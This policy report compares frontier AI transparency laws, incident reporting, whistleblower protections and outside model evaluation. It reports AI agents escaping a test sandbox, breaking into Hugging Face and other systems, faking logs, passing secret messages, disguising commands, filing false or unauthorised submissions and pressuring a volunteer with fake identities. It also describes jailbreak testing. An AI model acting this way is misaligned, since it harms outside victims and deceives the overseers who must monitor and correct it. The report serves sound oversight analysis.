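The European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the act also binds companies that don't sign. The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes. The code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories with models above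 the European threshold must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties under the AI Act August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| What large developers disclose | Safety framework; model reports; summaries of internal-use risk | The same, plus a statement of ownership | The same as New York, plus an annual audit | Safety framework; detailed model reports |
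| To whom | The public; internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services | The public; internal-use summaries go to the Department of Financial Services | The public; internal-use summaries go to the state's emergency management agency | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries where they help to assess or reduce risk |
| When | Model report by release; framework changes within 30 days; internal use every three months unless the developer sets another schedule | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | The same as New York; audit within 30 days of receipt | Model report normally by release; framework within five working days of its adoption |
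| Who enforces | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Attorney General | AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in penalties in Europe, against $1 million per violation in California. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted when SB 53 passed that Californian reports go on a website while European ones go to regulators. A developer can give regulators details of a weapons test that it could not safely publish, but outside researchers, journalists and rival companies can only find mistakes in what they can read. A developer that operates in both places has to publish a report and send one to regulators, so the AI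 Office should be able to see what a Californian summary leaves out.

The three state laws may in effect set a national standard. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common rules regardless of where their customers are. OpenAI has endorsed the idea, calling it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

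### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Publication is only one way for a government to get evidence. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against their 15 goals for evidence-seeking policy. The table shows their results, where "proposed" means a partial measure that was not yet law. The last column shows how the laws of California, New York and Illinois compare against the same goals as of late 2026, including parts that have not yet taken effect.

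| Goal | Brazil | Canada | China | EU | South Korea | UK | US | Three US states, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Government AI institute | Partly | Yes | Proposed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Registration of frontier models | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Proposed | Partly |
| 3. Intended behaviour and basic facts | Partly | Proposed | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
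| 4. Internal risk assessments | Yes | Proposed | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Independent risk assessments | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| 6. Plans to reduce risks | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| 7. Monitoring reports after release | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 8. Security measures | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
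| 9. Use of computing power | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Proposed | No |
| 10. Shutdown procedures | Yes | Proposed | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| 11. Documents open to the public (redacted) and regulators (in full) | No | Proposed | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| 12. Courts may compare developers' documents | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
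| 14. Whistleblower protection | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| 15. Incident reports | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The original table slightly overstates how much regulation existed. It counts Brazil's AI bill as enacted, but only the Senate had passed it by then, and Canada's bill had lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. A "yes" in the table also means only that a rule exists, not that it produces anything useful.

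The American states have closed five of the gaps, at least on paper, and narrowed five more. New York and Illinois, for example, will register developers but not individual models. From January 2027, large developers must file a statement of who owns them before they develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois, and those that fail to file can be fined $1,000 a day. Illinois also asks for machine-readable summaries in model reports, which should make it easier to compare companies. Independent assessment is still only partly covered, since California asks only whether outsiders took part and the Illinois audit checks compliance rather than the model itself.

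None of the three states requires developers to report how much computing power they use or to document how they would shut a model down, although SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut one down. The states also don't require regular reports on how people use a model after release. This may be the most important gap, because tests before release poorly predict what happens afterwards.

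No jurisdiction had adopted the twelfth goal, which would let a court hearing a case against one developer compare that developer's documents with its competitors' documents. This comparison would make it hard for a developer with unusually weak precautions to claim that they were normal.

### What the laws have produced so far

Developers have written new documents in response to the laws. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary commitment. Crowell & Moring describe a "Frontier Governance Framework" that a developer designed to match all three state laws. With separate documents, a company can be ambitious in the voluntary one and cautious in the one that a state can enforce.

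Developers' frameworks before SB 53 took effect were not very good by the standards of other dangerous industries. In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in those industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all the others would have scored 52%. Hardly any of the frameworks set a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate, or specified what ability in a model would make it pause development. Some of these criteria are hard to meet when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but a developer can name a stopping point without that estimate. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover thresholds for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't require developers to stop anything when a model crosses one.

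The first prominent allegation of a breach came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one could not do.

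The dispute would have been much harder to have without a published framework and a model report to compare. But it also shows how a vague framework protects the company that wrote it, because to win a case, the Attorney General would have to prove what OpenAI's sentence meant.

In August 2026, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, the chair of a legislative committee remarked that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Anyone can check whether a company has put a framework on its website, but outsiders mostly can't see whether the company follows it. The internal-use summaries are also confidential. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for submitting them but doesn't list who has submitted one.

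The annual reports that SB 53 requires from January 2027 may not help much, because they will cover safety incidents, reports from employees and possible changes to the law's definitions. The law does not require any agency to report which developers have published the required information or submitted their summaries. A list of names and dates would reveal no trade secrets and would answer most of the chair's question.

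### Which developers to cover

All three states decide which developers are covered by the amount of computing used to train a model, and which of those have the full duties by revenue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes the usual objection that fixed computing thresholds catch ordinary models as computing gets cheaper and miss smaller ones that reach worrying abilities through more efficient training. Newsom made much the same criticism of SB 1047, then signed a law with the same 10²⁶ threshold.

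He was not necessarily inconsistent. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor proxy for risk, and think that a rule restricting what developers may release would need something better. They think it is adequate for a disclosure rule until governments can evaluate models well themselves, because a company wrongly covered by the rule only has to do some extra paperwork. This answers only half of the objection, because if the threshold misses a dangerous model, the government doesn't get the evidence that the law was meant to produce.

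A revenue threshold has a similar weakness. It is easy to verify and spares small companies, but a start-up with billions of dollars in investment and no product could train a frontier model and have to publish only the seven basic facts. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

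### Who writes the standard

The states let developers write their own tests and safety levels instead of prescribing them. A test written into law in 2025 might well be useless by now. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules could.

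Holding developers to standards they write themselves discourages ambitious commitments. A developer that promises five tests and runs four breaks the law, while one that promises a single test and runs it complies, even though the first knows far more about its model. Both therefore have a reason to promise less the next year, which SB 53 allows if they publish the change and justify it.

Supporters can reply that readers will notice a thin framework and think less of the company. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, under which the government makes companies disclose enough for buyers to judge an investment, rather than judging it for them. The comparison is useful but doesn't entirely favour the states, because companies that sell shares must follow detailed accounting rules, which let investors compare companies' accounts. Investors also bear the loss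 if they choose badly, whereas many victims of an AI catastrophe would never have been customers.

The European code is a compromise. It specifies the risks that developers must assess and some of the methods, but lets developers set their own limits. New York's office could move in that direction through its rules. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

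### Cost and box-ticking

IBM and Meta objected to New York's original bill, arguing that small developers could not cope with it. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the state Assembly, replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million on training, PYMNTS reported. The final laws are even more lenient. California's law generally does not cover a company that adapts someone else's large model, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet its threshold themselves.

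*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), an article for a16z, argues that state bills like California's and New York's impose "complex, costly administrative processes" whose burden falls largely outside the state and far outweighs the local benefit. Duplication is a fair concern, since a large developer may soon report to three state agencies and the AI Office. But the three state laws require nearly the same documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core duties as intentionally harmonised, with differences mainly in audits, employee reports and the agencies in charge. California's legislature also noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Reliable figures on compliance costs would help both sides.

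Box-ticking is a more serious worry than cost. A company could publish a long framework, have an auditor confirm each year that it has the required headings, and run its models exactly as before. That is why Casper and colleagues' list includes independent assessments and comparison in court. The Illinois audit should address some of this problem because it must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have any real power. But an auditor who finds that a developer ran every test it promised will not have to say whether they were the right tests.

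## Incident reports and disclosures by employees

Incident reports record failures that happened in practice, often ones nobody had thought to test for, while a safety framework sets out what a developer intends to do about danger. Governments can get this information from the company or, if the company doesn't report it, from an employee. California's SB 53 provides for both kinds of disclosure, and its incident rules had their first serious test in July 2026.

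### How an event becomes evidence

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give three reasons to require reports: they alert people to new risks, push developers towards safer practices and show officials where rules are needed.

Several people have to act before an event can have any of these effects. Lawmakers define which events must be reported. Someone at the company notices the event and recognises that it fits the definition. The company reports it by a deadline to an agency, which separates urgent reports from trivial ones. Analysts then look for causes and patterns, and somebody publishes what other developers need to know.

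If the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow, the agency never hears of events that fall outside it. A short reporting deadline achieves little if the company is slow to notice the incident, because the deadline usually runs from discovery. An agency without experts may file a report and never act on it. If nobody publishes the lessons from an incident, another company can make the same mistake.

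Kolt and colleagues want reports to go to an agency that can keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what it learns and stay independent. Few agencies can do all of this, so Kolt and colleagues suggest splitting the work, with cybersecurity reports going to one body and biological ones to another. Public collections of incidents already exist, but in 2024 the largest, the AI Incident Database, covered only tangible harm from systems already in use. It left out near misses, which are events that could have done serious harm but did not.

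### The rules in California and Europe

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature defines as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
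- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and does so outside an evaluation designed to provoke this behaviour.

The first three require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to tell the state unless somebody got hurt. New York and Illinois use the same definition, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal analysis from LawAI. They object that if only mass harm triggers a report, the government will learn little from it that it doesn't already know.

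The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for these reports.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four events above | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
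| First report | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| Contents | The date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use | The chain of events, the harm, the cause, the developer's response and any related near misses |
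| Follow-up | Optional | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The reports that California receives are exempt from its public records law, but Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because only a handful of companies build frontier models, an incident summary detailed enough for other developers to learn from would probably identify the company involved.

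### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a network without open internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to look for them. They took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California State Assembly background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

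The public first heard of the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face, which detected it, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. At that point nobody had publicly linked it to OpenAI, which said on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

At a hearing of two state Assembly committees on 10 August, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come through the state's portal, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, replied that the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", but he gave no number. He had already acknowledged that the public knew about the recent incidents through voluntary disclosure, not a legal duty to report.

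Snow did not explain his reasoning, but most of it follows from the definition. Nobody died or was injured, and no one has suggested damage near $1 billion. That leaves only the fourth event, deception, which has three conditions.

The agents appear to have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company could say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, outside investigators reported in late August that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

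The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, a condition that Arnold and Llerena think is arguably met. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking inside a closed network, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on another company. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

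The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Someone has to judge whether a break-in that did little damage makes an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses materially more likely. Snow's conclusion is defensible but not obvious. The Assembly's background paper oversimplified the question by describing the duty as covering only death, injury and damage over $1 billion, which leaves out deception.

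This trigger is badly designed because a developer has to know whether its model practised deception, and what that implies about the risk of catastrophe, before it knows whether it must report to the state. At the hearing, 20 days after OpenAI had announced the incident, the company's John Lindsay said he could not yet legally classify it. The law allows 15 days for a report. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should not require such information in advance, because producing it is the purpose of a report.

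Defending SB 53, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company, and Newsom's office said it was designed to be updated. Bauer-Kahan saw "gaping holes" in the law, since a cyberattack could be very serious without costing $1 billion. OpenAI itself wants the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

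A mandatory report would not have told the state much anyway, since it could have consisted of a date, a reason and a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, and how long it took to notice. Some of these answers came out voluntarily. Hiscott and colleagues report that at a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI researchers described how the agents had cooperated. The company also gave outside investigators access, on condition that they did not examine how well it had responded. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack. Bauer-Kahan concluded that the voluntary account would probably be more useful than anything SB 53 could have produced.

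The European rules fit the event better because a serious cybersecurity breach counts whether or not a model deceived anyone. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

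### What developers disclosed, and how late

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test logs for similar behaviour. It found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that an outside partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, although the model's instructions stated that it had no access. This is the best evidence from 2026 that publishing incidents matters, because Anthropic apparently did not know about its own before OpenAI's announcement.

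Meta reported a similar break-in within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic had added a fourth case by September, and Google confirmed that month that its Gemini model had entered companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Reuters, rather than OpenAI, revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

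Some of the affected governments found out very late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

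In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did no harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic disclosed the false tip in October, along with other unintended actions. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form instead found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

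SB 53 would not have shortened these delays, because nobody was hurt. A stricter deadline would have shortened only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. To shorten the time before discovery, a law would have to specify how closely developers must monitor their agents and what records they must keep. GovAI recommends rules on preserving data and better ways of tracing an agent to its developer, so that victims know whom to contact.

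In October the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on handling incidents. In Britain, a committee of MPs asked the government in September what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate. As of 30 November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

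### How much to report

Cal OES has good reason not to want every incident reported. OpenAI's investigators had billions of agent actions to review, and Anthropic found one relevant case for every 47,000 logs. An agency that received a report of every oddity would be overwhelmed, and developers would spend time on paperwork that they could use to fix the fault.

A regulator that hears only about incidents that cause serious harm learns very slowly. Suppose that one escape in 100 causes serious harm, and that the number of escapes doubles from 10 in one year to 20 in the next. A regulator that receives a report of every escape will see the increase. One that hears only about the seriously harmful escapes has a 74% chance of receiving no reports in either year.

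Arnold and Llerena would define incidents more broadly when reporting them takes less work. A short report takes little work, so it can cover a wide range of events, including any that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose a security failure. Lawmakers could keep the narrow definition for more onerous disclosures. Arnold and Llerena also suggest that companies send a brief notice first and the details after the emergency is over, and report less urgent events periodically. This seems better than using a broad or narrow definition for every report, though officials would still have to read what arrives. In August, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Cal OES was still writing procedures for responding to reports. In November, Ziosi and colleagues listed triage among the open questions.

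A wider definition would still miss developers the law does not cover. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which freely available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. Frontier companies might not know about such an attack. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but Cal OES does not have to review their reports.

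### What aviation does differently

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

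The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. Analysts read each one, telephone the reporter if something is unclear, and then remove the names. They alert the people who can fix urgent hazards and put a selection of reports in a public database.

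To encourage reporting, the FAA generally does not fine pilots or suspend their licences for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents. Operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of crashes immediately, and the board investigates them independently.

SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but doesn't stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it. GovAI proposes testing a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. The case for one grew stronger in November, when California sued OpenAI over the break-in, because other developers may now be more reluctant to volunteer reports. A safe harbour could let a company gain immunity for recklessness by reporting it, which is why aviation excludes deliberate violations.

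The analogy with aviation has limits. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, so removing a name usually hides the person, whereas a frontier developer is easy to recognise even without its name. Pilots also have an unusually good reason to care about safety, because their own lives are at risk. Kolt and colleagues propose a different incentive for developers, who would receive safety information from their rivals only if they contributed their own. Even in aviation, reports do not show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and did not report it.

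### Employees as a source

The closest AI equivalent to a pilot who reports a safety incident is an employee who sees something go wrong. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the job had included studying what would happen once models could cheat their way through the company's infrastructure. Employees may therefore know about a danger long before it causes an incident.

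In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or using a contract to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The disclosure can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to address the issue.

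Some of the protections for employees who speak up are fairly strong. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates, and share the disclosures every quarter with all directors except any the employee accuses. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

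The main weakness is the narrow definition of a covered employee, who must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes a safety researcher, but perhaps not the engineer who maintains the test network and notices that an agent has left it. SB 1047 would have also protected contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

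The word "illusion" is a little harsh, because employees outside the covered group can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations. SB 53 makes that law more valuable, since a large developer that breaks its own safety framework now breaks the law. But many dangers in frontier AI violate no rule, and an engineer outside the covered group who sees a grave danger of this kind has much less protection.

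Even covered employees' disclosures face the same high bar as incident reports. OpenAI first detected strange agent behaviour in May. To be protected for reporting it, a safety researcher who noticed it then would have needed grounds to connect it to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, unless the company was also breaking the law. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to the press, nor does it forbid agreements that bar only public criticism.

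The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has explicitly applied to violations of the AI Act, and the AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. The directive also protects workers who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But it protects only reports of breaches of EU law, so in Europe too, someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule may be unprotected. It is also doubtful whether the directive would much help someone fired by an American company in San Francisco.

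Nobody outside the state government knows how many people have used California's protections. From January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and the governor an annual anonymised report on the employee disclosures the office has reviewed.

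## Testing by governments and independent evaluators

Incident reports and employee disclosures depend on someone inside the company coming forward. Outside evaluators can examine a system themselves and run tests that the developer did not think of or had little interest in running. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that US government testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser on its user's behalf. An attacker could combine the flaws to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers' attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had missed the flaws in its own security work but fixed them within one business day.

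Developers also miss problems they would want to know about. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen out dangerous requests. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog. Regular outside tests might have caught it sooner.

### What an evaluator needs

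The value of an outside evaluation depends first on what the evaluator can see. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send a model requests and read its replies will miss a lot. The table shows what each kind of access allows.

| What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model as customers see it | Attempts to provoke dangerous answers | Whether the model lacks an ability or merely refuses to use it |
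| The model without its safeguards | Measuring what it can do | How the developer trained it and uses it |
| The weights | Retraining the model and studying its internal workings | The same |
| Internal data | Checking test results, training records and logs, including those of unreleased models | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff | Asking what the records mean and what is missing from them | Whatever the staff don't know or won't discuss |

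An evaluator can have one kind of access without the others. When METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, spent the autumn of 2026 at Anthropic, it saw scores for unreleased models but never used the models. Government testers have often been able to attack a model but had little information about how the company runs it.

An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. Until recently, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of its risk reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under those terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but it doesn't show how developers use a veto in general, because the public never sees the reviews that developers block.

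In October 2026 Anthropic gave up the veto for future work. It now offers METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Sizov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic can still demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

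### The government institutes

Britain set up the first government institute for testing frontier AI in 2023. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government created it without passing a law. At the Bletchley Park summit that year, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before and after release. The agreement was not binding, and Politico reported in April 2024 that several companies had yet to provide a model before its release.

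Access has improved since then. Some developers gave AISI versions of their models without the usual refusals, along with unpublished information about their safeguards. By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. It had over 100 technical staff that year and a budget of about £66 million, which is large for a public body in this field.

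AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. They needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, about a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of work would not stop a determined attacker, and the figure depends on the testers' skill. But this is one of AISI's more useful results, because the same team attacked models from different companies, which gives a comparison that no developer can produce alone.

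The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It started with far less money than its British counterpart. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. In August of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Its testers found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

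CAISI does not need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But CAISI is not a neutral judge between American and Chinese products, because its duties include opposing what its department considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Other researchers can at least repeat this evaluation, because DeepSeek's models are public.

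Both institutes have relied mainly on developers' consent, which helps technical cooperation but leaves a developer free to offer less next time. AISI reports that in 2026 it and Australia's institute agreed to share research findings, and that Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety. Such arrangements could help governments that have no testers of their own. Anthropic and other companies also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though such a pledge doesn't settle what the evaluators may see.

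Government testing can go wrong. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real volunteer on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code, according to Anthropic's account as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

### Two investigations by METR

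METR has had deeper access to companies than most outsiders. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the risk from agents that the companies use internally, and METR had access to their most capable internal models. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents came fairly close to this description. METR's warning was public, but no one was required to act on it.

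Two later investigations, one at OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face and one at Anthropic, show how much the terms of access affect what the public learns.

| | OpenAI, published August 2026 | Anthropic, published November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the agents did and why | How much AI is speeding up AI research |
| Time with the company | Six days on site, for three people | Eleven weeks, for the equivalent of two and a half people |
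| Period studied | 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July 2026 | March 2024 to October 2026 |
| Main evidence | Over 70,000 messages and files that agents posted; about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning | Scores for released and unreleased models; data on computing power, staff and AI use; about 15 interviews |
| Left out | The adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes | How Anthropic divides computing power between safety and capabilities |
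| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None, but free model use |
| Redactions | Few that mattered to the conclusions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators who visited OpenAI were two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes two further visits in August. The third visit came about because the investigators had pointed out in their second draft that their data was incomplete, and OpenAI responded with a fuller set of transcripts.

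If the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have misunderstood the term "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the agents' messages. They had taken it for a stage in a joint project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of the agent coordinating hundreds of others.

Wijk and colleagues also changed the public account of the agents' motive. OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test, as The Decoder recounts. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers within hours of setting up a shared message board. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. A developer that responded by hiding its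 answer keys better would therefore not have addressed the main reason for the attack.

The evidence had gaps that more access would not have filled. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the record. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, an agent had disguised one command as another, always on a small scale.

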